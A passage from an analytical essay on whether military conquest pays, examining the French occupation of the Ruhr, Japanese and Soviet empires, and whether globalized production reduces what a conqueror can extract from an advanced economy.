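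French ministers then gave very different accounts of the bill. The finance minister asked parliament for 196 million francs for the first four months, of which he thought the troops would have cost 36 million had they stayed home. That left 160 million. In May the premier, Raymond Poincaré, claimed a profit. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923) reported his figures for the period up to May 1:

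| Item | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Customs, export licenses, forests and fines | 36.00 |
| Coal and coke seized | 36.68 |
| Total receipts | 72.68 |
| Cost of the occupation | 63.65 |
| Surplus | 9.03 |

If the occupation cost the finance minister's 160 million francs, the same receipts leave a loss of 87 million. His figure was a request for funds, not a record of spending, but Poincaré was defending his own policy and had good reason to choose a low figure. In August the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* put receipts at 97 percent of expenses, according to the Waikato Times' *French Rule in Ruhr* (1923). The occupation was probably close to breaking even by then, after seven months of resistance.

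Resistance ended because Germany could no longer pay for it. The government had lost tax revenue from its main industrial region and was printing money to support idle workers there. By the end of November one US dollar was worth 4.2 trillion marks. The blockade had disrupted food supplies, and Fischer reports that food riots broke out across the Ruhr and that 300,000 starving children were evacuated to farms elsewhere in Germany. Gustav Stresemann, who became chancellor in August, called off the resistance on September 26. In November the mine owners signed agreements with MICUM and resumed deliveries.

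After that, the occupation made money. Marks calculates that receipts exceeded all expenses, including the cost of occupying the Rhineland, by nearly 900 million gold marks. The profit was modest at first and very considerable once passive resistance had ended. A gold mark was worth roughly four paper francs in 1923, so even Poincaré's optimistic figure for the surplus in the first months was only about 2 million gold marks.

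British officials at the time called the occupation unprofitable because it brought in far less than the 1921 reparations schedule required. The schedule set annual payments of 2 billion gold marks plus 26 percent of the value of German exports, and the occupation's entire net profit was less than half of one year's fixed payment. Marks considers the comparison misleading because the schedule was defunct by 1923 and Britain was proposing to excuse Germany from all payments for four years, so the realistic alternative to the Ruhr receipts was no payment at all. This is persuasive if France would otherwise have had to accept the British plan. But Germany was still delivering most of its coal quota in 1922, when the British delegate estimated the shortfall at about 17 percent. If France could have kept accepting partial deliveries, it gained less from the occupation than Marks's total suggests.

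Fischer concludes that France derived little material benefit from the Ruhr. He offers no accounts of his own to compare with Marks's, but he considers the wider consequences. French finances deteriorated, and France had to seek help from Britain and the United States, which did not want it to dominate Europe. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany resumed reparations on easier terms and France had to leave the Ruhr. Marks agrees about the political outcome, writing that Poincaré "had won the war" but "lost the peace." Although the occupation's yield was positive, it probably left France worse off overall.

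### What "ruthless" means

Liberman attributes the failures in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation to a lack of ruthlessness. This explanation risks being circular, because one can always say after a failed occupation that the occupier should have been harsher, and then no outcome could refute the theory. To test it, we need a measure of ruthlessness that does not depend on whether the occupation paid.

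The number of victims is one measure of repression, and it does not support the theory that harsher repression extracts more from an occupied population. France and Belgium deported well over 100,000 people from a small region in 1923 and still struggled to get coal. Germany killed thousands of civilians in Belgium in 1914 and gained little. In Eastern Europe during the Second World War, it killed millions and extracted only a small fraction as much per person as it did in the west.

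A narrower definition of ruthlessness works better. An occupier is ruthless if it ensures that people who refuse to work cannot eat, and removes anyone who could organize them. Germany did not meet the first condition in Belgium, where foreign relief fed the population. In the Ruhr, Berlin paid people not to work until the German currency collapsed, and the occupation became very profitable soon afterward. This definition fits the timing of these events, and one could apply it to a new occupation before knowing the result.

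The French won in the Ruhr in September 1923 because the German government, which was paying the strikers, went bankrupt. The French do not seem to have become much harsher that month, so outside support seems to have mattered at least as much as the occupier's character. Governments that want to deny a conqueror his profits might therefore do more by planning how to feed and pay strikers than by counting on patriotism. Belgium held out this way for four years because its relief came from abroad, while the Ruhr held out for only eight months because the German government was funding resistance from an economy that had just lost the Ruhr's output.

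Liberman recognizes reasons for failure other than a lack of will. The conqueror may care more about strategy than revenue, the territory may be too poor, or he may not hold it long enough for his investments to pay off. These exceptions are all plausible, but a theory with this many is hard to refute when there are only five occupations to study.

### Did conquerors choose the easy countries?

Brooks warns, in discussing France, that a country which is easy to conquer is probably also easy to exploit, and he thinks this applies to Liberman's whole sample. The sample includes an occupation only if the conqueror won and then controlled enough territory to attempt extraction. This excludes Britain in the Second World War, Vietnam from 1946 to 1975 and Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. Danchev had a similar worry when he asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza.

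Vietnam and Afghanistan are weak counterexamples because neither was an industrial society, and Liberman's theory predicts low yields and difficult policing in poor rural countries. Britain is a better counterexample, but it also had the English Channel and a powerful navy, and its escape from invasion is not evidence of how its factory workers would have behaved under German rule. The Channel Islands, the only part of the British Isles that Germany occupied, gave the Germans little trouble, but they were too small and too heavily garrisoned to show how mainland Britain would have responded.

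Comparing the same population under different conditions removes much of the problem of differences in national character. The people of the Ruhr refused to produce in the spring of 1923 but were producing for the occupiers by the winter, with no change in their national character. Belgium yielded little to Germany in the First World War, but in the Second it gave up a larger share of its output than France did. The Belgian comparison is imperfect because the relief program of the First World War had no equivalent in 1940, and Germany at first seemed to have won for good. But these are differences in circumstances, which Liberman's theory is about, rather than in how docile the Belgians were.

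If Brooks is right, countries that fought longer should have yielded less once they were conquered, but the German occupations in Western Europe don't show this pattern. Norway fought for two months in 1940 and contributed more per person than the Netherlands, which surrendered after five days, or France, which lasted six weeks. Denmark gave up within hours and delivered a far smaller share of its output. Four countries are too few to prove much, and Norway's figure was high partly because Germany stationed such a large army there. A proper test would cover many more attempted conquests, including failed ones, and would measure each population's willingness to fight before the outcome was known.

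Germany itself also fits Brooks's argument poorly. It fought until its capital fell in 1945, and then its people offered the occupying armies very little resistance. Brooks accepts that the Soviet Union moved substantial resources out of East Germany just after the war. A state can organize millions of people to fight an invader, but once it has collapsed, each person faces the same choice as the steelworker alone.

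Selection makes Liberman's cases a poor basis for estimating what a conqueror could take from an average industrial country. But if aggressors pick targets they expect to subdue easily, those are the countries at risk, and the historical yields are a reasonable guide to what an aggressor might hope to get from them. Brooks concludes that scholars have to find out whether resistance appears and whether it reduces the conqueror's gains, rather than assume either.

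### Does information technology help the occupier?

The quagmire view might be right about later economies even if it was wrong about the factories of 1940. In *Primed for Peace* (1990–91), Van Evera accepted that Nazi Germany had kept production fairly high in France and Czechoslovakia while subjugating their people. But he argued that nobody could do the same to a modern high-technology economy, because its engineers and managers need foreign publications, travel, personal computers, photocopiers and a free press to do their work. People can also use all of these to spread subversive ideas, so a conqueror would have to ban or restrict them to keep political control, and the economy would "wither in captivity."

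Unlike the older quagmire view, this argument does not require anyone to resist, because the damage comes from the conqueror's precautions against resistance. A physicist who is willing to work for the occupier becomes less useful once the police have confiscated her computer and cut off her foreign journals. If Van Evera is right, the conqueror loses its profits even when collective-action problems and hunger keep people from resisting.

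Liberman replied that the same technology helps the police. In a passage that Brooks quotes, he lists bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerized data banks, and says all have "more Orwellian than libertarian applications." He also thought that better transport and communications made it easier to punish resistance. An occupier with these tools might not need to ban computers, since he could let the physicist keep hers and read what she writes on it. Brooks finds this reply persuasive, although he thinks advanced economies have, for other reasons, become less profitable to conquer.

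Van Evera's main evidence was the Soviet Union, which tightly controlled information technology, foreign publications and travel. Its growth slowed after 1970 and stalled in the 1980s, and its leaders then loosened political controls, hoping to revive the economy. But the Soviet Union also had central planning and a huge military budget, so its decline cannot show how much harm the censorship did. China has since built a large high-technology sector while censoring the internet and watching its citizens closely. This is strong evidence against the idea that police control must wreck a high-technology economy, but weaker evidence about conquest, because most Chinese engineers do not regard their government as a foreign occupier.

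## Can an industrial empire pay for decades?

Germany held France for four years, and French troops left the Ruhr after two and a half. An occupier with so little time can skip repairs, run down stocks and ship machines home, because it will be gone before output falls. One that plans to stay for decades has to choose between taking assets now and taxing what they produce later. Liberman studied two empires that lasted long enough to face this choice, Japan's in East Asia and the Soviet Union's in Eastern Europe.

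### Plunder now or taxes later

Suppose a captured factory contains machines worth 100 units, and a tax on its output would bring in 10 units a year. Ignoring interest, a conqueror who expects to lose the territory in five years would get 50 units by taxing the factory and 100 by taking the machines. If he expects to stay for twenty years, taxes would bring in 200. Removing and transporting the machines also lowers their value. If they are worth only 40 units to him afterward, taxes would bring in more than seizure after four years instead of ten.

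The economist Mancur Olson used similar reasoning in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) to explain how governments arise. A *roving bandit* takes everything he can carry and moves on. Where such bandits are common, people stop producing anything worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* settles, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as tax. His victims keep the rest, so they have a reason to work and save, and he ends up with more than he could have plundered. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but fought off roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

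A stationary bandit will even pay for roads and courts. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he keeps spending until the last dollar he spends raises income by three dollars, which returns one dollar to him. He also raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. His subjects are still better off than under anarchy.

All this depends on how long the ruler expects to last. Olson argues that an autocrat who expects a short reign does best to confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that time. He classed foreign invaders as roving bandits, and Brooks follows him, arguing that invaders normally have short horizons and that no institutions or voters in the conquered country restrain them. The lack of restraint discourages investors, which matters most where wealth depends on innovation. But some conquerors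 mean to stay, as Japan did in Korea, which it ruled for 35 years.

Rulers may also want something other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones, because Olson treats the stationary bandit roughly as a profit-maximizer, and Stalin and Mao were stationary too. Olson himself thought that autocrats' pursuit of military power, prestige and territory cost their societies more than their palaces did. A ruler who wants a military buffer may wreck factories he could have taxed, or subsidize a population he could have exploited, and the Soviet Union did both in Eastern Europe.

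### Japan builds an industrial empire

Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910 and overran Manchuria, in northeastern China, in 1931. Its officials surveyed farmland to tax it, and built railways, ports and irrigation works, much as Olson's theory would predict. Colonial statistics are imperfect, but they suggest that output in Korea and Taiwan grew by around 4 percent a year between the early 1910s and the late 1930s, at least as fast as in Japan. Korean manufacturing grew by about 10 percent a year from a very small base. By 1940 heavy industry made up nearly half of manufacturing there, including large chemical plants in the north that ran on new hydroelectric dams.

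Manchuria received the most capital. Japanese companies and investors, closely directed by the government, put nearly 6 billion yen into it between 1932 and 1941, equal to about a third of Japan's national output in 1936. Coal production roughly tripled between 1931 and the early 1940s, and pig iron production rose about fivefold. Other governments also built up this industry. Zhao, in a thesis on the region, describes a "heavy industrial state" that persisted from 1918 to 1954 under warlord, Japanese, Nationalist and Communist rule.

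By the mid-1930s Korea was sending nearly half of its rice crop to Japan, and Taiwan was sending rice and most of its sugar. Koreans ate much less rice per person than they had in the 1910s, and more millet. But these shipments overstate what Japan gained from its colonies, because Japanese merchants mostly paid for them. If Japan could have bought the same rice in Southeast Asia at the same price, ruling Korea added nothing to its gains from that trade. Japan did gain from the rents and profits of its landlords and companies, and from being able to pay in yen when it was short of foreign currency. During the war it also took labor directly, bringing around 700,000 Koreans to its mines and factories, many of them by force.

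Control was fairly cheap in Japan's two older colonies. From 1905 Taiwan's colonial government managed without regular subsidies from Tokyo. Korea's government needed a subsidy in most years, on the order of 10 million yen, and Tokyo also paid for two army divisions there. In the 1920s Korea had about 20,000 police, or roughly one for every thousand people, and many of them were Korean.

Manchuria is harder to assess because it is unclear how much of Japan's military spending there to count as a cost of occupation. The Japanese army fought guerrillas there for much of the 1930s, but most of the roughly 700,000 soldiers it had in the region by late 1941 were facing the Soviet border. Counting the cost of all these soldiers would wipe out any plausible yield, but some of it should be counted because they also kept order.

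Japan probably made a net gain from Taiwan and Korea, though as a share of output it was well below what Germany took from France. Japan probably put more capital into Manchuria than it got back, because mines and steelworks take decades to repay their cost and Japan held the region for only fourteen years. In August 1945 the Soviet army overran Manchuria and began dismantling its factories. Edwin Pauley, whom President Truman sent to inspect the damage, valued the equipment taken at $858 million and the total loss to Manchurian industry at about $2 billion. The Soviet Union had agreed that Manchuria belonged to China and did not expect to stay, so it had little reason to leave the machines in place.

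### Reparations from East Germany

The Soviet Union began the same way in Germany. According to Soviet Foreign Ministry figures in the encyclopedia article *History of East Germany*, special "trophy" battalions removed 1.28 million tons of materials, 3.6 million tons of equipment, and large quantities of farm produce. The Allies did not count anything taken before August 2, 1945 as reparations. Moscow wanted 10 billion dollars in reparations from Germany as a whole, compared with the 128 billion dollars it estimated in war damage.

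Many of the dismantled machines rusted in railway yards because nobody could reassemble them. In 1946 Moscow began to shift from what Olson calls a roving bandit, who plunders and moves on, to a stationary one, who takes a regular share of output. It took ownership of about 200 large firms in its zone and had German workers run them in place, with much of the output going to the Soviet Union.

The CIA's *GDR Reparations to the USSR*, from the early 1950s, puts East German reparations for 1945 to 1951 at 31.6 billion marks, an average of 4.5 billion a year. Its figures for 1950 and 1951 are firm, but those for earlier years are estimates. The CIA expected payments to continue at about 4 billion a year until at least 1955. But in June 1953 East German workers rose against an increase in their production quotas, Soviet tanks put the rising down, and Moscow gave up further reparations from January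 1954.

Cold War reparations totals need some caution because they had diplomatic uses. In *Die Reparationsleistungen der SBZ/DDR im Spiegel deutscher und russischer Quellen*, a later study based on German and Russian sources, Karlsch explains that the subject remained highly sensitive until 1990. The 1953 London debt agreement left open the possibility of further Allied claims if Germany reunified, so a German government had reason to show that the country had already paid a great deal.

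Bunce (1985), in *The empire strikes back*, judges that after the war the Soviet Union received about as much capital from its client states as the United States gave Western Europe through the Marshall Plan. She considers the bloc under Stalin close to an ideal empire for its ruler. Local communist leaders owed their positions to Moscow, so they governed on its behalf and spared it the expense of governing directly.

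Brooks argues that Moscow's gains from East Germany were largely offset because it extracted hardly anything from the other countries it occupied. But taking nothing from Poland would offset those gains only if holding Poland was expensive. The case that the Soviet empire did not pay is much stronger for its later decades, when Moscow was paying to keep it.

### Cheap oil for expensive machines

The Soviet Union supplied its allies with oil, gas and ores in exchange for machinery and other manufactured goods. The bloc's trade organization, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (CMEA), had rules for setting the prices, which Crane (1988) describes in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe*. Under a 1958 agreement, prices stayed fixed for five years at the average world price of the previous five. After the oil shock of 1973–74, Moscow secured a new formula that updated prices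 every year to the average of the previous five. For oil in 1981, that average comes to 93 rubles a ton. The bloc paid 95, while the world price was 192.5.

Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous estimated what this trade cost the Soviet Union compared with selling and buying at world prices. Crane reproduces their figures, together with the oil prices:

| Year | Estimated subsidy to six allies (billion 1984 dollars) | Bloc oil price (rubles per ton) | World oil price (rubles per ton) |
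|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.6 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| 1972 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| 1974 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 60.7 |
| 1978 | 6.5 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
| 1981 | 15.6 | 95.0 | 192.5 |
| 1983 | 10.2 | 138.8 | 159.5 |

Marrese and Vanous's yearly estimates for 1970 to 1984 add up to about 118 billion dollars, although Crane's text gives 110 billion. The subsidy mostly rose and fell with the gap between the world oil price and the price the allies paid. Even in 1970, when the allies paid more than the world price, Marrese and Vanous found a subsidy of 2.6 billion dollars. Much of their total comes from the high prices that Moscow paid for East European machinery.

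A simplified version of an example in Crane shows how much the estimated subsidy depends on the value assigned to machinery. The Soviet Union sends Bulgaria oil priced at 1 billion rubles and receives machinery priced at the same amount, so the trade balances. On the world market, the oil would sell for $2 billion and the machinery for $0.5 billion, so the subsidy is $1.5 billion. If the machinery is really worth $1 billion, the subsidy for the same goods falls to $1 billion.

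Nobody knew what the machinery was worth. Negotiators started from the prices of similar machines made by Western companies such as Siemens, then had to guess a discount for lower quality and poor servicing. The Soviet negotiators worked for trade organizations, not for the factories that would use the machines, so they suffered little if they overpaid. Some of their East European counterparts reportedly brought wine and appliances to Moscow to help the negotiations.

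Crane treats the Marrese–Vanous estimates as an upper bound, relying on a check by the economist Raimund Dietz. Dietz used Marrese and Vanous's exchange rates to calculate how Soviet terms of trade (the quantity of imports that a given quantity of exports buys) had changed. The rates implied that the terms had improved more with Eastern Europe than with the West. That is implausible, because energy prices had soared and energy made up a larger share of Soviet exports to the West.

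The Soviet Union almost certainly gave Eastern Europe a large subsidy in the years after the oil shocks. East Europeans could reasonably feel that they were the ones paying, since by 1982 they were shipping 48 percent more goods than in 1970 for the same quantity of Soviet imports. But the empire's yield depends on what Moscow could have earned without it, and by 1981 Soviet exports to the West bought two and a half times as much as in 1970. Selling all of the bloc's oil to the West might have lowered the world price, which is another reason to think estimates of the subsidy are too high.

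### Did the Soviet empire lose money?

Brooks cites several pieces of evidence against Liberman's claim that the Soviet empire paid. RAND, an American research organization, estimated that the empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980. Only 64 percent of this, or about 1.9 percent of national product, went to Eastern Europe, and the rest went to allies and clients elsewhere. Randall Stone, whose 1996 study Brooks considers the best researched, found that a serious problem in the early 1970s had become a threatening crisis by the mid-1980s. Stone also reported that the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was shocked in 1988 by an estimate that the subsidy was 17 billion dollars a year.

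The trend was less steady than this suggests. *The costs of the Soviet empire* (Wolf, 1986) extended the RAND estimates to 1983 and found that costs had fallen appreciably since 1980 but remained substantial. The estimate that shocked Ryzhkov is also puzzling, because world oil prices had collapsed in 1986. If the bloc still based its oil price on a five-year average, its members were probably paying more than the world price by 1988. A $17 billion subsidy would then have to come largely from overpriced machinery, which is the hardest part to measure.

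Liberman accepted that the subsidies were large but argued that the satellites spent even more on their armed forces, and that this spending served Soviet purposes. His argument has some merit, because if Moscow had collected tribute from Poland and spent it on Polish divisions, the tribute would count as yield. It makes little difference if Poland paid for the divisions itself. RAND, in a study of East European military budgets for the US Defense Department, treated these allies as substantial contributors to the forces facing NATO.

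The divisions' value to Moscow is hard to determine. Suppose a satellite receives a subsidy of 10 and spends 15 on its army. If that army is as useful as a Soviet one, Moscow gains 5. If it is half as useful, Moscow loses 2.5. Moscow breaks even if it is two thirds as useful. Brooks doubts that the real armies came close to that. Moscow had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia and backed martial law in Poland, so it could hardly count on their soldiers. He thinks only the East German army was good enough to match NATO's, and it might have refused to fight West Germans. Liberman conceded that the reliability of these forces was hard to judge, so his positive balance has little support.

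Soviet garrisons make the empire's net gain or loss even more uncertain. The subsidy figures in the Heritage Foundation's *Gorbachev's Brest-Litovsk* include economic and military aid but leave out the "enormous cost" of Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Liberman argues that these forces were mainly there to face NATO, since Moscow needed large-scale military intervention only three times in four decades. Brooks replies that the same evidence could equally support the opposite conclusion, since East Europeans may have stayed fairly quiet only because so many Soviet troops were there.

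A better test is how many troops Moscow could have sent home if the local population had been loyal. Nobody knows that number, but it would have to be very small for the occupation to look profitable in 1980, when the subsidies already exceeded what Moscow was visibly taking.

The subsidies may have been a cost of control. Crane concludes that Moscow held down the price of oil to limit the damage to its allies' economies and prevent unrest. Moscow also let its allies run up debts in a crisis. Its trade surplus with Poland, which it financed with cheap loans, rose from 2 million rubles in 1979 to 1.1 billion in 1981, as the Solidarity trade union challenged the government. Marrese and Vanous think Moscow was deliberately buying allegiance, country by country. Crane doubts this because neither side could know the size of the payment, and he finds that the differences in subsidies between countries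 fit differences in their energy, capital and labor. In his view, much of the subsidy was a by-product of a trading system that Moscow valued because it kept the bloc independent of the West.

Whether the empire paid over the whole period depends on when the gains came. The Marshall Plan provided about 13 billion dollars, or roughly 56 billion at 1984 prices. If Moscow took that much after the war, as Bunce's comparison implies, its early gains equaled about half of the later subsidies, which had an upper bound of 118 billion. But the gains came some thirty years earlier, and at 3 percent real interest, 56 billion grows to about 136 billion in that time, more than the upper bound. This crude calculation omits the garrisons, the cheap loans and everything between the mid-1950s and 1970, but it suggests that Moscow might have gained from trade and reparations over the whole period while losing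 money every year by the end.

Liberman warned that the archives might change conclusions about whether the Soviet empire paid. Brooks writes that evidence from Soviet sources has since strengthened the view that it was a burden. He cites research showing that Soviet leaders saw it that way, and he considers its cost a principal reason they gave it up.

### From poor empires to rich ones

Korea's economy in 1910 was based on rice farming. Japan could raise Korean output by bringing in railways, fertilizer and factories of kinds already used elsewhere, and then take a share of the increase. An advanced economy already has these things, so its conqueror would have more to take at first but could not count on the same easy growth to pay for a long occupation.

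Eastern Europe is a closer comparison, at least in part. Brooks doubts that Bulgaria or Romania was modern at any point in the Soviet period, but East Germany and Czechoslovakia had been industrial for generations. Central planning caused much of their later weakness. Crane notes that the Soviet-type economies used far more labor, capital and energy per unit of output than Western ones, and that the region would have been worth much more to Moscow if it had performed like Western Europe. A conqueror who left markets in place might have had a richer territory to tax. The Soviet losses therefore partly reflect communism. They also reflect the direction of trade, since a ruler that imported oil from its provinces would have gained from the price rises that hurt Moscow.

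Popular demand for higher living standards was a problem for the Soviet empire, and it would probably be a worse one in a rich country. Bunce finds that from the mid-1950s East European governments came under pressure both to keep growth fast and to raise consumption, and that they passed the cost on to Moscow. Poles went on strike in 1970, 1976 and 1980 over policies that threatened their standard of living, though none of them was close to starving.

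In the earlier illustration of Liberman's argument, a conqueror could take up to 320 of the 400 units each person in a rich country produced. If people will stay quiet only if they keep 380, he can take only 20. Stalin held consumption down by terror, and his successors were less willing to do so. No industrial empire has been ruled by Stalin's methods long enough to show whether those methods would have kept the yield high.

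## Does globalized production lower the yield?

A conqueror who copied Stalin's methods might hold down wages and prevent strikes for decades. Brooks argued in 1999 that even such a conqueror would get much less out of the most advanced countries than earlier conquerors got out of industrial ones. He expected the yield to fall even if nobody resisted, because companies now spread the making of a single product over several countries and more of a rich country's wealth depends on what its people know.

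This claim is milder than Angell's. Brooks does not expect the yield to be zero, and he limits the claim to the most advanced economies. He concedes that none of his arguments is decisive alone and relies on their combined weight.

When Angell wrote, companies controlled few businesses in other industrial countries. In 1914 only 8 percent of the world's foreign direct investment (businesses that companies control in other countries, having bought or built them) was in Western Europe, and 76 percent was outside Europe and North America. By 1993, 43 percent was in Western Europe and 27 percent in North America. In 1992 multinational companies had about $7 trillion in sales from international production, more than twice the $3 trillion in trade between unrelated companies.

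### Wealth that depends on skilled people

In a knowledge-based economy, output depends mainly on people's skills and innovation, and less on land or basic machinery. Nike was an extreme case in the 1990s, with its management and research in Oregon and all of its production abroad. An army that occupied Oregon would have captured Nike's researchers but none of the factories that made its shoes.

Several scholars had already argued that conquerors could not exploit such an economy, mostly because patriotic workers would withhold their knowledge. Brooks thought this only repeated the quagmire view, which Liberman had answered. He looked for reasons that would apply even if workers did not care who ruled them.

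Unlike farmland, skilled people can leave a conquered country, as the political scientist Richard Rosecrance had pointed out, and the most skilled are usually the most able to do so. Brooks gives this little weight, because a conqueror who strikes quickly and closes the borders can keep most of them. He writes that if flight were the only difficulty, Liberman would probably be right to dismiss it. East Germany's history supports him. More than two and a half million people left between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, but the Berlin Wall then stopped almost everyone else.

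Plunder also becomes less rewarding. A conqueror could ship home the grain and machines of a farming or basic industrial country, but the machines used in advanced manufacturing are worth much less without the people who have learned to run and repair them. The conqueror can take a few key people too, as the Soviet Union did with German scientists after 1945, but deporting whole workforces would soon destroy what he hoped to gain. The German machines that rusted in Soviet railway yards are good evidence that machines lose value when moved without their workers, but they date from the 1940s, so the problem is older than the knowledge-based economy. It also affects only a conqueror who moves the machines, and Moscow soon stopped doing so.

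The investment problem Brooks describes is worse for a conqueror who stays. New products need money before anyone knows whether they will sell, and investors supply it only if they expect to keep the returns. Brooks draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued in 1989 that investors will believe a government's promises only if it accepts rules it cannot easily break. An invader is not bound by such rules, so by this argument investors would not trust it to let them keep their returns.

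Suppose a project costs 10 units and has a one-in-five chance of earning 60, so it returns 12 on average. If investors think there is a one-in-four chance that the conqueror will confiscate a successful project, the average return drops to 9, below the project's cost, so they don't invest. A finished steelworks can run for years without new investors, but a software or drug company without them soon falls behind its rivals. The conqueror could finance the project himself, which would leave less capital for his own economy, or borrow abroad, where lenders who doubt his promises would charge a high interest rate.

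The German occupation of the Netherlands provides some evidence against this, because companies kept investing. But they were expanding familiar kinds of production to fill orders they already had, so the case provides little evidence about whether anyone would have financed unproven inventions.

Conquest may also reduce innovation, because conquerors usually supervise an economy closely, although they do not have to. They want to know that people are working, that nobody is supplying the resistance, and that the factories are making things the conqueror can use. Brooks cites management research which finds that companies with rigid hierarchies innovate less, and comparisons of national economies that suggest the same pattern. The political scientist Robert Bates argued that central direction worked tolerably well while economies relied on plant and machinery, but less and less well as they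 came to rely on skill.

Skilled work is also hard to supervise. A foreman can weigh the coal a miner digs, but he cannot tell whether an engineer who has produced nothing all week is wasting time or close to solving a difficult problem. Economists call this *hidden action*. Because skilled workers may shirk if no one watches them, an occupier has a reason to supervise them more closely than miners, but closer supervision discourages the experiments he needs from them.

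Research on companies supports each of these points about innovation and supervision, but Brooks has to infer that they apply to an occupied country. Ordinary employers can't directly observe how hard their engineers are thinking either, and many pay bonuses for designs that work. A conqueror could do the same. The bonuses would come out of what the engineers produced, so the yield would fall by the cost of the bonuses rather than by the full value of the effort that would otherwise be lost.

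Lost innovation also takes time to reduce output much. If occupation cut an economy's yearly growth from 2 percent to 1 percent, output would be about 4 percent lower after four years than it would otherwise have been, and about 26 percent lower after thirty. An occupier that wants trucks for next year's campaign, as Germany did in 1940, can ignore this loss. It matters much more to a conqueror counting on decades of revenue to recover the cost of an expensive war.

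### Capturing one stage of production

A *value chain* is the sequence of stages, often in several countries, by which companies design, make and sell a product. Brooks argues, for example, that a conqueror who seized a country with a car industry once got nearly everything he needed to build cars. Now one country might make the engine, a second the body panels, a third the suspension and a fourth the transmission, so he would have to conquer all four to control the whole chain.

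Companies have dispersed production by buying parts from foreign suppliers and by moving stages of production to their own foreign branches. Figures for the branches are limited, but American multinationals' exports within the same company grew by nearly two thirds between 1977 and 1982 and by more than 70 percent between 1982 and 1989. By then, trade within companies made up a third of American exports and over 40 percent of imports. It was most common in machinery, computers, electronic components and transport equipment. A conqueror who controls these industries can use them to make weapons for the next war, so they have high cumulativity.

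An invented example shows how dispersed production can hurt a conqueror. Suppose he captures a transmission plant that buys foreign parts and materials for 70 units a year and sells its transmissions for 100. Ignoring wages, he keeps 30. If his suppliers charge 20 percent more because shipping is riskier or they fear he will not pay, the inputs cost 84 and he keeps 16. If an embargo cuts off the inputs, he gets nothing until he replaces them. The table compares this plant with an older kind that makes most of its own parts.

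| | Plant that buys most of its inputs abroad | Plant that makes most of its own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Foreign inputs | 70 | 20 |
| Conqueror keeps | 30 | 80 |
| Conqueror keeps if inputs cost 20 percent more | 16 | 76 |
| Loss from the higher prices | 47 percent | 5 percent |
| Conqueror keeps under an embargo | 0 until he replaces the inputs | 0 until he replaces the inputs |

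The same rise in prices costs the conqueror almost half of his income from the specialized plant and a twentieth of his income from the older one. Wages increase the share he loses from the specialized plant. If it pays its workers 10, his income from it falls from 20 to 6 when prices rise.

Brooks writes that a plant is proportionately less valuable to a conqueror by itself than as part of a complete production chain. For a whole country, this is true only if trade breaks down. A country that stops making complete cars and specializes in transmissions will make many more transmissions and probably become richer. As long as parts keep arriving and customers keep buying, it has at least as much for a conqueror to tax as before. Dispersing production across countries lowers the yield by giving foreign suppliers and customers the power to interrupt that income.

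The bottom row of the table shows that self-sufficiency must be nearly complete to protect a conqueror from an embargo. Even the older plant stops if the 20 units of inputs it buys are essential. French factories in the early 1940s made most of their own components, but many stood idle because they could not get coal. German-occupied Europe is therefore good evidence that missing inputs can lower a yield, and that conquerors never captured industries as complete as Brooks suggests. Germany still gained a great deal from France, so missing inputs can do a lot of damage without making an occupation unprofitable.

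### Can the conqueror work around the gaps?

Brooks considers whether a conqueror might still profit from an incomplete value chain by filling the gaps, selling what he has, or collecting the profits of companies headquartered in the captured country.

To fill the gaps, the conqueror can build new plants, convert existing ones or buy the missing parts on the open market. Brooks replies that all of these cost money, and that earlier conquerors had to spend less on them or nothing at all. Suppose that after an embargo the conqueror needs two years and 60 units to set up replacement suppliers for the transmission plant, and that their parts cost 90 a year where the foreign ones cost 70. He earns nothing for two years and 10 a year after that, so he needs eight years to recover his 60 units. Germany held France for half that time. If he stays for thirty years, he still makes a profit, but it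 is 220 units, about a quarter of the 900 he would have made with the original suppliers.

The conqueror could avoid having to complete the chain by selling the component to its old customers. Brooks accepts that this might work for a while, and that the conqueror could even set the price if the part is important and hard to replace. If the carmakers had no other source of transmissions and paid 20 percent more, the conqueror would keep 50 units a year where the previous owners kept 30. But many multinationals use several suppliers for a part, and Brooks expects them to move their orders elsewhere as soon as they can. The plant might be damaged in a counterattack, its new ruler might confiscate their property, and war and sanctions make deliveries unreliable. If a foreign company owns the plant, it will also stop paying for improvements, so the plant will become outdated.

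This reply is convincing for parts that many companies can make. It is much less convincing for a part with a single source, because customers need years to develop another and may prefer dealing with a conqueror to closing their own factories in the meantime.

Most multinationals have their headquarters in rich countries, so the conqueror of such a country could try to collect the profits that their foreign branches send home. Brooks argues that these profits will shrink if the conquest disrupts production. Managers could also redirect the money to regional headquarters abroad, which many companies have, and they can move liquid funds out electronically, as Kuwait's banks did when Iraq invaded in 1990. Brooks adds that profits on paper are worth less to a conqueror than factories that can quickly add to his military power, but that depends on what the conqueror can buy. Francs were enough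 for Germany in 1940 because French manufacturers would make trucks in exchange for them, but a conqueror under embargo might find nobody willing to sell him what he wants.

Some of these losses do not belong in the yield. Brooks relies partly on sanctions and military retaliation to explain why customers and suppliers would leave, although his own accounting excludes both. The yield falls if a supplier raises its prices because it expects the conqueror to confiscate its goods, but if the supplier's government forbids it to sell, the loss counts only toward the full balance. In the invented example, the fall from 30 units to 16 could easily happen without other governments acting. A fall to zero would then be much less likely, since some supplier would usually sell to the plant at a high enough price.

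The distinction matters because outside governments have to choose to impose sanctions and keep them in place. A country that hopes its value chains will deter an invader is partly relying on other countries' willingness to bear the cost of cutting them.

### Sharing the development of technology

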